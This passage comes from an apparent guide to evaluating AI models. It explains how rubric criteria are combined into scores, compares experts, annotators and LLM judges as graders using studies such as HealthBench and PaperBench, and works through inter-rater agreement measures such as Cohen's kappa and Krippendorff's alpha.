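| Reply | Failed checks | Weighted sum | Pass-all | Gates on facts and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The kettle reply, with its postage error | Facts | 0.6 | Fail | Fail |
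| Correct but curt | Tone | 0.9 | Fail | Pass |
| Correct but rambling and curt | Clarity, tone | 0.7 | Fail | Pass |
| Right about the refund, but calls a frayed cord safe | Safety | 0.7 | Fail | Fail |

A weighted sum lets strengths make up for weaknesses. This is useful for tracking gradual progress, but a rambling reply and a dangerous one can both get 0.7. Some benchmarks, such as OpenAI's HealthBench, subtract points for harmful content, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

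Failing a check with weight w limits the total to 1 − w. With a pass mark of 0.75, the dangerous reply would fail because it can't get more than 0.7, but the rambling one would fail too. The shop could raise the weight for safety until only the dangerous reply failed. That would work until someone added new criteria and reduced the old weights to make room for them.

The pass-all rule accepts a reply only if it passes every check. If a product has five checks, passes each 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, the pass-all rate is

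0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

So 23% of replies fail at least one check, even though each check has a high pass rate. Real failures often occur together. The pass-all rate could be anywhere from 75%, if no reply failed more than one check, to 95%, if the same 5% of replies failed all five. The shop can't work out the pass-all rate from the five separate pass rates, so it has to count the replies that pass every check.

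Grading mistakes add up in the same way. If each of five judges wrongly fails 3% of good replies, and their mistakes are independent, about 14% of flawless replies will fail at least one check. Adding a check also lowers the share of replies that pass every check, even if the product hasn't changed. A sixth independent check that 95% of replies pass would lower that share from 77% to 74%.

*AI Evals* recommends a pass-all rate over a weighted score, as long as readers can also see the rate for each check. A team can be pleased that a composite score rose from 3.2 to 3.7 without knowing what improved for users. *AI Evals* also suggests calculating separate pass-all rates for failures that should block a release and failures the team can tolerate.

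That is close to gating, in which one critical failure decides the result regardless of the other grades. The shop's gates are refund facts and safety, much the same requirements it used to filter replies before comparing its two assistants. The judges for these gates need the most careful testing, because no other grade can make up for their mistakes.

### PaperBench's tree of requirements

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses a weighted sum on a much larger scale. An AI agent has to reproduce the results of a machine-learning paper, writing all the code itself. The benchmark covers 20 papers, and OpenAI developed each rubric with the paper's authors.

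Each rubric is a tree. The top node is the reproduction of the whole paper, and its branches are the paper's main results. The branches divide until every end point, or leaf, is a requirement that a grader can mark as met or not met. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves, about 416 per paper. Some leaves require the right code to be present, others require it to run, and others require the results to match the paper's.

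The grader marks only the leaves. Every node above them gets the weighted average of the nodes directly below it:

score of a node = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Take an invented paper with two experiments, weighted 3 and 1. In the first, the code has weight 2, running it has weight 1 and matching the result has weight 1. In the second, the weights are 1, 1 and 2. An agent writes correct code for both experiments, but none of it runs:

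- First experiment: 2/4 = 0.50
- Second experiment: 1/4 = 0.25
- Whole paper: (3 × 0.50 + 1 × 0.25) / 4 ≈ 0.44

The agent gets 44% without reproducing any results. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure progress towards a hard goal, since agents that can write the code would otherwise get the same zero as agents that can do nothing. But the score would be misleading if the aim is to decide whether the agent replicated the paper, and matching the main result should then be a requirement. In OpenAI's original test, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%, and agents did far better at writing code than at matching results.

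One advantage of the tree over a flat list is that splitting a requirement into ten smaller ones doesn't change the weight of that part of the task, because the ten share the original weight. In a flat list with one point per item, the same split would make that part count ten times as much.

### When the rubric doesn't determine a winner

A rubric can define every criterion well and still leave open how they combine. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, illustrate this with the question "How can I get to campus?" Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions the cost. Answer B gives one short recommendation. The rubric has four criteria and no weights:

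| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| **Total for A** | | | **0.70** | **0.30** |
| **Total for B** | | | **0.30** | **0.70** |

Answer A wins by 0.40 with the first weighting, and answer B wins by 0.40 with the second. Both weightings fit the rubric, so two graders could agree about every criterion and still choose different winners. Direct grading has the same problem, because with a pass mark of 0.5, answer A passes under one weighting and fails under the other.

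The rubric determines a winner only if the same answer scores highest under every weighting the rubric allows. If every criterion has some weight, this happens when one answer is at least as good as the others on all the criteria and better on at least one.

In November 2026, Pan and colleagues released TradeoffBench to test whether judges recognise the difference. In the main experiment, judges saw which of two answers had won each of five criteria, so they didn't have to read the answers themselves. The instructions told them to name a winner only if it was at least as good as the other answer on all five, and not to decide by majority vote. Judges could also choose "underdetermined".

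Six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, running without step-by-step reasoning, handled every clear win and every tie correctly. But on 1,345 pairs where each answer won at least one criterion, they still named a winner at rates ranging from 9% (Mistral Small 24B) to 81% (GLM-4 9B). When Pan and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, models chose the same answer both times in 577 cases. In all of these cases, the chosen answer had won more of the criteria, so the choices matched a majority vote, which the instructions ruled out.

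Reasoning almost removed this fault. In a similar test, three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements. But a judge can't follow a rule that the rubric leaves out. GPT-6.1-sol read the actual answers for 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders. When the explicit rule was included, it named a winner in none of the 400 cases. When the instructions didn't specify how to handle trade-offs, it named one in 176 (44%), and in 119 of those it didn't state the assumption behind its choice. The output format also differed between the two conditions, which may account for part of the change.

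Naming a winner without a rule for weighing the criteria can be reasonable when someone has to choose. But readers can't tell which weighting produced the result, and another judge, or the next version of the same judge, may use a different one.

A team that can't agree on exact weights can set a range for them. Pan and colleagues tried this on 30,425 human comparisons of chatbots, each with verdicts on four criteria and an overall verdict. Requiring the winner to be at least as good on all four criteria decided 78% of the comparisons. Limiting each weight to between 0.20 and 0.40 decided another 756, or 2.5%, in which one chatbot won three criteria and lost the fourth. Where the person had named an overall winner, the rule contradicted that choice in 3.9% of the added cases and 0.9% of the original ones.

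A clear rule also can't correct criterion grades that the intended judge would dispute. In another dataset, people's overall choices contradicted their own criterion scores in only 0.6% of the 2,707 comparisons that the strict rule could decide. When Pan and colleagues replaced each person's criterion scores with the average of three other people's, the figure rose to 28.8%. This is another reason adding up separate grades can poorly predict one expert's overall score.

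The gates settle the shop's most important trade-offs, because a reply with a wrong refund decision or dangerous advice fails however charming it is. The shop needs weights only for clarity and tone, and only if it wants to rank the replies that pass.

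## Experts, annotators or a language model as grader

The shop's safety check takes more knowledge to grade than its other three. Suppose a customer writes that the plug of a new kettle gets hot, and the assistant replies: "Plugs often get warm with powerful appliances. If it worries you, try an extension lead." The reply is friendly and consistent with the refund policy. An electrician would fail it, because a hot plug can mean a loose connection and an extension lead can overheat too.

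The shop could ask a domain expert, a trained annotator or an LLM judge to grade this reply. They differ roughly as follows:

| | Domain expert | Annotator | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they find | Subject errors, including ones the rubric leaves out | Breaches of clear written rules | Breaches of specific criteria, and some subject errors |
| Consistency | Experts differ in severity and emphasis | Better once the rules are settled | Usually repeats its own verdicts, including the wrong ones |
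| Cost and speed | Minutes per output, at professional rates | Minutes per output, at lower rates | Seconds per check, often for less than a cent |
| Accountability | Can explain a verdict and answer for the standard | Can explain a verdict under someone else's standard | Can generate an explanation, but the team has to answer for the verdict |

### Errors that annotators miss

Some of the best evidence on annotators comes from machine translation, where professionals and untrained crowd workers have graded the same outputs. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) regraded translations from a 2020 competition, covering 1,418 segments of text translated from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English. Each segment had ten translations, two or three of them by people.

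The competition's crowd workers ranked a human translation from Chinese last of nine, but the professional translators ranked both human translations first. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expertise, because the crowd workers judged the translations against an English reference, while the professionals also read the Chinese.

Freitag and colleagues therefore also had new crowd workers and professionals use the same scale, from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). For German, the crowd workers' average scores for the ten sets of translations ranged only from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. The crowd workers apparently missed many of the errors that separated good translations from bad ones. They also ranked a deliberately reworded human translation fifth, while the professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues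 think crowd workers prefer literal translations because those are easier to check.

Trained annotators should do better than crowd workers, but training them to use a rubric won't teach them the subject. Husain and Shankar warn in *AI Evals* that people without subject knowledge often produce superficial or incorrect labels. They also say plenty of faults take no expertise to spot, such as a chatbot getting confused when someone sends several short messages in a row.

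### Errors that LLM judges miss

An older experiment suggests that LLM judges have tastes closer to the public's than to experts'. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 25 questions on dietetics and 25 on mental health. Ten dietitians, ten clinical psychologists, ten members of the public per field and GPT-4 chose the better answer to each question:

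| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 with experts, when told to act as one | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with the public | 80% | 80% |

The figures for GPT-4 are all multiples of 4%, so each of the 25 questions probably counted once. If so, telling GPT-4 to act as an expert changed the result on one question per field, and GPT-4 agreed with the public on only four or five more questions than it did with experts.

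The written explanations are more informative than the percentages. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave someone a probable diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed harms like this. It also treated extra detail as a sign of clarity, while the experts preferred short answers that a worried client could follow.

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges*, found the same pattern in a larger comparison of 11 models with human graders on 20 datasets. On graded scales, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. But the two groups generally graded different datasets, so the experts' tasks may have been harder.

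Their main finding was how much the results varied between tasks. These are some of the scores for GPT-4o, one of the two best models on average:

| Task | Measure | GPT-4o | One person with the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in maths solutions | Rank correlation | 0.82 | – |
| Recipes | Rank correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Factual consistency of summaries | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| English–German translation, 2020 | Rank correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
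| English–German translation, 2023 | Rank correlation | 0.22 | – |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

Models sometimes refused to grade sensitive material, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced the missing grades with random ones. Random grades pull kappa towards zero, so they can't explain a result of −0.24. All these models are now old, but the variation is a good reason to test a judge on the task it will grade, even if it does well on other tasks.

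Newer model judges still miss errors that take subject knowledge to spot. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a project that trains medical models, a clinician checked 60 synthetic training examples and found six factual errors and four unsafe recommendations. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma 4 31B each found three of the errors and two of the unsafe recommendations. A broader test flagged any example that scored low on any of five criteria. With Gemini as judge, it caught nine of the ten examples the clinician had rejected, but it also flagged 17 of the 50 the clinician had accepted. The sample is small, and another clinician might have flagged different examples.

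Missing information seems to be especially hard for model judges to detect. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM 70B and GPT-5 mini as judges on 540 answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. Clinicians had recorded what each answer left out and how much harm that could do. The judges' scores separated complete answers from incomplete ones little better than chance, with results of 0.49 to 0.56 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Clinicians using these scores to choose which answers to read would still have had to read about 90% of them to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

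Even when a judge agreed with the clinicians' labels that an answer was incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician's reason was that the answer lacked a warning about weights that could fall on a pregnant woman's abdomen, while the judge's was that it lacked a list of conditions that make exercise unsafe.

### How HealthBench tested its grader

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) has physicians write the standard and a model apply it. It consists of 5,000 conversations about health, with 48,562 criteria specific to those conversations, according to the National Law Review's article *HealthBench*. Each criterion has positive or negative points, and GPT-4.1 decides whether a reply meets it. The score for a conversation is

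score = points for all criteria met / total positive points available

Suppose a reply about chest pain can earn 9 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 5 for advising them not to drive, and can lose 8 for recommending an unsafe drug. A reply that advises calling an ambulance but recommends the drug scores (9 − 8) / 14, or 0.07.

OpenAI tested the grader on 29,511 judgements, each about whether a reply met one of 34 general criteria. Between two and five physicians had labelled each one. The measure was macro F1, which combines two kinds of accuracy. For the label "met", precision P is the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that match the physician's label, and recall R is the share of the physician's "met" labels that the grader reproduces. Then

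F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Tossing a coin would score about 0.5 or less. To get a human baseline, OpenAI compared each physician with the others who had labelled the same reply.

GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as much as physicians agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. *MeditronFO* repeated the test with Gemma 4 31B, which scored 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians.

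This is weaker support for the benchmark's scores than it seems. The physicians' own agreement was modest, and the test covered only the general criteria, while most of the benchmark's criteria are specific to one conversation. *MeditronFO* also shows how much the choice of grader matters. These are the scores of one model, gpt-oss-120b, under three graders:

| Grader | All conversations | Hard conversations | General criteria only |
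|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

Gemma and Qwen differed by 9.4 points overall even though they graded identical answers. GPT-4.1 graded a separate run of the model. Gemma was stricter than GPT-4.1 on the general criteria and more lenient on the specific ones. A test that used only general criteria couldn't have revealed that leniency.

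OpenAI has since released HealthBench Professional, which has 525 tasks selected from 15,079 conversations with clinicians. Its scoring adjusts for length, because longer replies can influence automated graders, as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains. *MDIA* (2026) raises the concern that a company that sells models has a conflict of interest when it also provides the benchmark.

### When a judge seems better than a physician

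*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, allows a comparison between physicians and current model judges. Two physicians independently decided whether replies met the criteria in 77 cases, and a group that included physicians settled their disagreements, producing 997 final labels. Nine judge configurations graded the same replies. Their F1 against the final labels ranged from 0.795 for GPT-6.1-Sol to 0.851 for Qwen3.8 27B, a fairly small open model. The two physicians' F1 against each other was 0.756.

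It would be a mistake to conclude that all nine judges grade better than a physician. Suppose two physicians are each right 86% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76

A judge that is right 85% of the time would match the correct labels more often than the physicians match each other, even though it is slightly less accurate than either of them. Measured against the final labels, the physicians had F1 scores of 0.858 and 0.898, higher than any judge's. That comparison favours the physicians, because the final labels started from their verdicts. The study therefore supports the narrower claim that the best judges come close to a single physician when the criteria are specific.

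All nine judges were also stricter than the final labels. On average, GPT-6.1-Sol's scores for whole cases were 0.22 too low and Qwen's were 0.05 too low. *MedRealMM* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, reports a similar result. GPT-5 agreed with a physician panel less on criteria that award points (0.768 on a coefficient similar to kappa) than on those that deduct them (0.920), probably because the physicians were more willing to give credit. So the common complaint that LLM judges reward whatever looks right applies mainly to open questions, such as which answer is clearer. When they grade against a list of specific requirements, they may instead refuse credit for something a reply only implies.

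### What experts leave unwritten

Experts often apply standards that they have never written down. The electrician may fail the reply about the hot plug without being able to list everything that a good safety answer needs. Husain and Shankar suggest drawing out these standards by asking an expert to think aloud while reviewing a few outputs, which can take as little as an hour. In *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues tested a similar approach on oil-drilling reports. Instructions distilled from expert annotators brought larger models much closer to the experts than a minimal prompt did, but small models had difficulty applying the instructions.

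A rubric will always leave out some of what an expert knows, because nobody can foresee every mistake. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model insert one medical error into otherwise unchanged answers, then graded both versions with the rubrics of HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks. The scores often stayed the same. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high did not change the score because no criterion covered it. Clinicians reviewed a sample of the inserted errors, and in about 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change a diagnosis or treatment.

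In an earlier test, Farrow and colleagues used rubrics that listed specific medical facts. When they removed those criteria, ties between correct answers and subtly wrong ones rose from 3.6% to 39%. A human grader who checked only the remaining criteria would probably give more ties too, but an expert who read the whole answer might notice an error such as a wrong dose.

But experts get tired. Each professional translator in Freitag and colleagues' study checked between 6,830 and 10,210 segments for errors, and probably read the last hundred less carefully than the first. The shop can check for fatigue by repeating ten early replies at the end of a session and seeing whether the grades change. It can also save experts effort by showing the customer's message, the policy and the reply on one screen.

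### Cost, speed and responsibility

Hisada and colleagues budgeted 15 minutes for a physician to review one case's rubric, which had about 13 criteria, and grade a reply against it. One physician would need about 19 hours for all 77 cases. At the study's average pay of roughly ¥10,750 an hour, that comes to about ¥207,000, or $1,400 at 150 yen to the dollar. The physicians also checked the wording of the criteria in that time, so grading alone would have cost less.

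Qwen3.8 27B made 6,552 judgements an hour on a single graphics processor, so it could grade all 997 items in about nine minutes. Grading them with Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive judge, would have cost about $6, and with Gemini 3.8 Flash on its low setting, less than $1. Human grading is expensive even when the graders aren't experts. RAND's non-expert graders cost more than $6 per essay.

Qwen was also fairly consistent. When it graded the replies three times, any two runs gave the same verdict on 92% to 94% of the items. The two physicians agreed with each other on 76%, but that figure measures agreement between two people, who may catch each other's mistakes, rather than a model's agreement with itself.

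If a customer is hurt after following the advice about the plug, the shop can ask the electrician why they passed the reply. An LLM judge can also generate an explanation, but it can't take responsibility, so someone at the shop has to answer for the decision to rely on it. The shop may also be unable to run the same judge again, because companies can retrain or retire closed models at any time, as Bavaresco and colleagues point out. The shop should keep the judge's verdicts and prompts, or use an open model it can store.

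### One deciding expert or several

Husain and Shankar recommend that most small and medium-sized companies appoint a single expert, whom they call a "benevolent dictator", to decide what counts as good. For a mental health chatbot, this might be a psychologist. Other people can give their opinions, but having one decision-maker keeps the standard consistent and stops the team from getting stuck in arguments. Husain and Shankar suspect a product is trying to do too much if it seems to need five experts to judge a single conversation. They make an exception to the single-expert recommendation for large organisations that work across several subjects or cultures.

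The main objection to using experts is that the choice of expert can change the result. When Freitag and colleagues had six professionals mark errors in translations from Chinese, the strictest gave an average error score of 6.27 and the most lenient 3.50. The professionals graded different mixes of documents, which may explain some of the gap. An expert's severity matters a great deal when a team has to show that a product's failure rate is below a fixed limit, but less when the team compares two versions, because a strict expert is strict with both.

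Experts also disagree about what is important. One German translator often marked phrases as awkward, while another hardly ever did. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians wrote their own rubrics for the same cases, and each rubric was used to rank ten clinical notes per case. The median rank correlation between two clinicians' rubrics was only 0.38 to 0.43 (Kendall's tau). Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.4 means that two rubrics put 70% of pairs of notes in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Many of the notes were similarly good, which makes agreement harder. Still, a team with only one clinician would not have seen this disagreement.

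Simply combining several experts' opinions doesn't solve this. HealthBench merged criteria from different physicians, and Hisada and colleagues found that some of the criteria contradicted each other. In one example, a breastfeeding mother's antidepressant made her drowsy. A response suggesting that she split or skip a dose would earn 7 points under one criterion, but lose 10 under another if it didn't tell her to consult her psychiatrist first.

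Their own procedure is a good compromise. One specialist revised the whole rubric for a case, so that its criteria fitted together. Two other physicians then reviewed it independently, and a smaller group settled their objections. The reviewers objected to only 6.4% of the criteria, although they might have objected to more if they had started from scratch.

Husain and Shankar's position is also less absolute than the word "dictator" suggests. In *Evals for AI Engineers* (Shankar and Husain, 2026), they write that no one person can catch every type of error in complex fields such as medicine and law. The shop can apply both views. Its refunds manager has the authority to decide what the refund policy means, so a second manager's opinion would add little. No single electrician has that authority over what is safe, so a second electrician should independently grade some of the same safety replies,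 and the shop should investigate any disagreement before it settles the rule.

### Dividing the work

The shop can use more than one kind of grader. Experts are most useful for setting the standard and labelling a test set, because other graders' mistakes are measured against the experts' labels. The refunds manager and the electrician should each write definitions for their own subject and label real replies, including borderline ones.

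Annotators can take over once the rules are settled. They can check whether a reply states who pays the postage, and pass any case the rules don't cover to the refunds manager. They shouldn't have to guess whether a hot plug is dangerous. Some tasks need graders with more expertise than annotators but less than experts. For example, the study-tool company AnkiHub hired fourth-year medical students to grade medical content.

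An LLM judge that agrees well with the experts' labels can then grade far more outputs than people can. A judge may match the experts on some checks but not others. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. The shop might therefore use a judge to check refund facts and have people grade safety.

Suppose the assistant sends 10,000 replies a month and the shop uses a judge for all four checks. Those 40,000 judgements would cost $34 to $234 at the prices in the Japanese study, depending on the judge and the length of the prompts. A person spending one minute on each reply would need 167 hours.

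Szymanski and colleagues suggest using LLM judges to eliminate the weakest models, then asking experts to assess the rest. This works well for choosing between assistants, because a judge can misgrade many individual answers and still identify the worst system. Using a judge to choose which individual replies an expert reads is riskier. If the electrician sees only the replies that the judge has flagged, they may never see the advice about the extension lead. They should also read a random sample of the replies that passed.

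## When human graders disagree

The shop has a second electrician grade some of the same safety replies. The two electricians grade 100 replies without seeing each other's verdicts:

| | Electrician B: pass | Electrician B: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Electrician A: pass** | 85 | 5 |
| **Electrician A: fail** | 5 | 5 |

The electricians agree on 90 replies, but their kappa is only 0.44. The graders in the earlier kappa example also agreed on 90 out of 100, of which they both passed 45 and both failed 45, and their kappa was 0.80.

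### Why kappa falls when most replies pass

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is high when nearly everything passes. Each electrician passes 90 replies. If their grades were unrelated, both would pass a given reply with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. That makes p_e 0.82, and kappa is

(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

We would expect 82 agreements by chance, and the electricians reached only 8 of the other 18.

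Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this effect as a paradox in 1990, and statisticians still argue about whether it is a defect. Critics point out that two graders' kappa can change a lot even when their accuracy doesn't. Suppose two graders are each right 94.7% of the time, on good and bad replies alike, and make their mistakes independently. If half the replies are bad, their grades will on average match the earlier example, with a kappa of 0.80. If 5.3% are bad, they will on average match the electricians' table, with a kappa of 0.44.

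Defenders answer that the labels really are less useful in the second case. When half the replies are bad, 94.7% of the replies that a grader fails are actually bad. When only 5.3% are bad, that share drops to half, because there are so many good replies that even a small error rate fails as many of them as it does bad ones. An engineer working through one grader's list of failures would then spend half the time on good replies.

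Some statisticians prefer other corrections for chance. Prevalence-adjusted kappa sets p_e to 0.50 however common each grade is. Kilem Gwet's AC1 sets it to 2π(1 − π), where π is the average pass rate, which gives 0.18 for the electricians. The last column below shows what these measures give two graders who never read the replies and each pass 90% of them at random:

| Measure | Earlier example | Electricians | Random graders |
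|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Share of one grader's failures that the other also fails | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Kappa's defenders have the better argument here, because a measure that gives 0.78 to people who read nothing is a poor guide for a team looking for rare failures. But a low kappa doesn't show that the graders were careless, since kappa also depends on the replies they graded. The shop should publish the four counts and the share of failures the graders had in common alongside kappa.

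Kappa is also imprecise when failures are rare. The 95% confidence interval for the electricians' kappa of 0.44 runs from about 0.16 to 0.73, compared with 0.68 to 0.92 in the earlier example. The shop could narrow the interval by adding replies that are likely to fail, but the new kappa would then describe that mixture instead of the shop's ordinary replies.

### Weighted kappa for numbered scales

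Two members of the support team grade the clarity of another 100 replies from 1 to 3:

| | Second grader: 1 | Second grader: 2 | Second grader: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First grader: 1** | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| **First grader: 2** | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| **First grader: 3** | 0 | 5 | 30 |

They agree on 80 replies, chance agreement is 0.335, and plain kappa is 0.70. All 20 disagreements are between neighbouring grades, but plain kappa would count a 1 against a 3 as no worse than a 2 against a 3. Cohen published a version in 1968 that gives larger disagreements a larger penalty:

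κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij o_ij) / (Σ w_ij e_ij)

Here o_ij is the share of replies that got grade i from the first grader and grade j from the second, and e_ij is the share expected by chance. The penalty w_ij is (i − j)² with quadratic weights, so a one-grade gap has a penalty of 1 and a two-grade gap has a penalty of 4.

The observed penalty is 0.20 × 1 = 0.20. By chance, 42% of replies would get neighbouring grades and 24.5% would get opposite ones, for a penalty of 0.42 × 1 + 0.245 × 4 = 1.40. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.20/1.40 = 0.86.

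If the same 20 disagreements were all between 1 and 3, ten in each direction, plain kappa would hardly change, at 0.69. Quadratic-weighted kappa would fall to 0.50, which much better describes two graders who give opposite grades to a fifth of the replies.

Weighted kappa depends on the choice of weights, though. Linear weights, which make a two-grade gap only twice as bad as a one-grade gap, give 0.78 for the table above. Quadratic-weighted kappa also tends to rise as a scale gets longer, so 0.86 on a three-grade scale isn't comparable to 0.86 on a seven-grade scale. If the shop sends any reply that gets a 2 or a 3, confusion between those two grades does no harm, so it should merge them and calculate plain kappa, which is also 0.78.

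### Krippendorff's alpha for many graders

Cohen's kappa needs two graders who have both graded every reply. In a busy support team, each reply might get one, two or three grades, depending on who is at work. Klaus Krippendorff's alpha allows for this. It compares the disagreement within replies, D_o, with the disagreement that would arise if the same grades were shuffled among the replies, D_e:

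α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Take six replies and three graders, with some grades missing:

| Reply | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | Pass | Pass | – |
| 3 | Fail | – | Fail |
| 4 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 5 | – | Fail | Fail |
| 6 | Pass | – | – |

Reply 6 doesn't count because it has only one grade. The other five replies have 12 grades in total, 7 passes and 5 failures. Graders disagree only on reply 4, where two of the three pairs of grades differ. Each reply counts in proportion to its number of grades, so D_o = (3 × 2/3) / 12 = 0.167. D_e is the probability that two grades drawn from the 12 differ, which is 2 × 7/12 × 5/11 = 0.530. Alpha is 1 − 0.167/0.530, or 0.69.

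Five replies are far too few for a real estimate, but the arithmetic is the same for thousands. On a numbered scale, the squared difference between two grades can replace the check for whether they differ. Lopsided data affects alpha too, and for the electricians' table alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

Teams often want to know what value is good enough. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed the best-known labels for kappa in 1977, including "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80, but said the divisions were arbitrary. Krippendorff suggests an alpha of at least 0.80, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions, which is also a convention. With a cut-off of 0.60, a team would accept the two 94.7%-accurate graders on one batch of replies and reject them on another. The clarity grades would score 0.70, 0.78 or 0.86 depending on the weights.

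How much the disagreement matters depends on the decision being made. Both electricians report a 10% failure rate, so a manager who only wants to know whether the rate has doubled since last month can probably tolerate their disagreement. An engineer who needs reliable examples of dangerous advice can't, because each electrician passed half of the answers that the other failed.

### Finding the cause

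These coefficients don't show why graders disagree, but the direction of the disagreements is a useful first clue. The electricians' ten disagreements split evenly. If A had instead passed all ten and B had failed them, kappa would be 0.46 instead of 0.44, but the explanation would almost certainly be different. Random slips would produce such a one-sided split about once in 500 times, so B would probably be stricter or be reading the definition differently.

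The shop then has to look at individual replies. It can return each disputed reply to both electricians a few days later, without showing them the earlier grades. Each one grades it again, names the clause behind the grade, and states whether the opposite grade would also be reasonable. The answers point to one of three causes:

| Cause | What the shop finds | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | One electrician changes the grade and can point to a line they missed | Correct the grade. If slips are common, shorten the sessions or improve the screen |
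| Unclear definition | Both keep their grades, but they read a clause differently or can't find one that applies | Amend the clause and grade again, as in the revision loop |
| More than one reasonable grade | They agree on the facts and on what the definition means, and each accepts the other's grade as reasonable | Record both grades |

Tone often causes disagreements of the last kind. Suppose the definition is "Pass if a typical customer would not feel brushed off", and the assistant writes: "These things happen! Your $64 will reach you on Friday." One grader finds this friendly and the other flippant. Both understand the definition, and both can imagine customers reacting either way. The shop could force agreement by banning exclamation marks, but it would fail many replies that customers like.

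If the shop mistakes this disagreement for an error and corrects one of the graders, that grader may start guessing what colleagues will choose.

### Forced choices and response sets

Most grading forms make graders pick one grade even when they think two are reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how this affects a team that uses the grades to choose an LLM judge. "Rating indeterminacy" is its term for items with more than one reasonable grade. An earlier workshop paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, traces the problem to ambiguous or vague instructions. Clearer instructions help, but Guerdan argues on the study's software page that they rarely remove the problem completely for subjective qualities such as helpfulness.

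The alternative to a forced choice is a response set, in which graders mark every grade they consider reasonable. For a pass/fail criterion the possible sets are {pass}, {fail} and {pass, fail}. An earlier version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describes how these sets turn into ordinary labels:

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ is the share of graders who would settle on each response set if they worked carefully. E accounts for their mistakes, F describes how graders choose a single grade when their set contains several, and O is the distribution of grades that the team sees. Many combinations of θ and F produce the same O, so the team can't infer from forced choices which grades graders consider reasonable.

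Suppose five graders all think that either grade is reasonable for "These things happen!", and all five give the assistant the benefit of the doubt when they have to choose. The label is a unanimous pass, so kappa and alpha wouldn't reveal any problem with this reply. The shop then tests two LLM judges on it. Judge X also rates both grades as reasonable but outputs "fail" when it has to choose one. Judge Y rates only "pass" as reasonable. Judge Y matches the label and judge X doesn't, even though judge X, like the graders, rated both grades as reasonable.

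### The toxicity experiment

In one task, Guerdan and colleagues had judges rate the toxicity of online comments from the Civil Comments dataset. Human raters had labeled the comments "very toxic", "toxic" or "not toxic", based on how likely a comment was to make someone leave a discussion. Raters who were unsure were counted under "not toxic". The researchers chose comments on which raters had disagreed. They gave each judge two prompts, one asking for the single best option and the other for all options that could reasonably apply, and ran each prompt ten times per comment.

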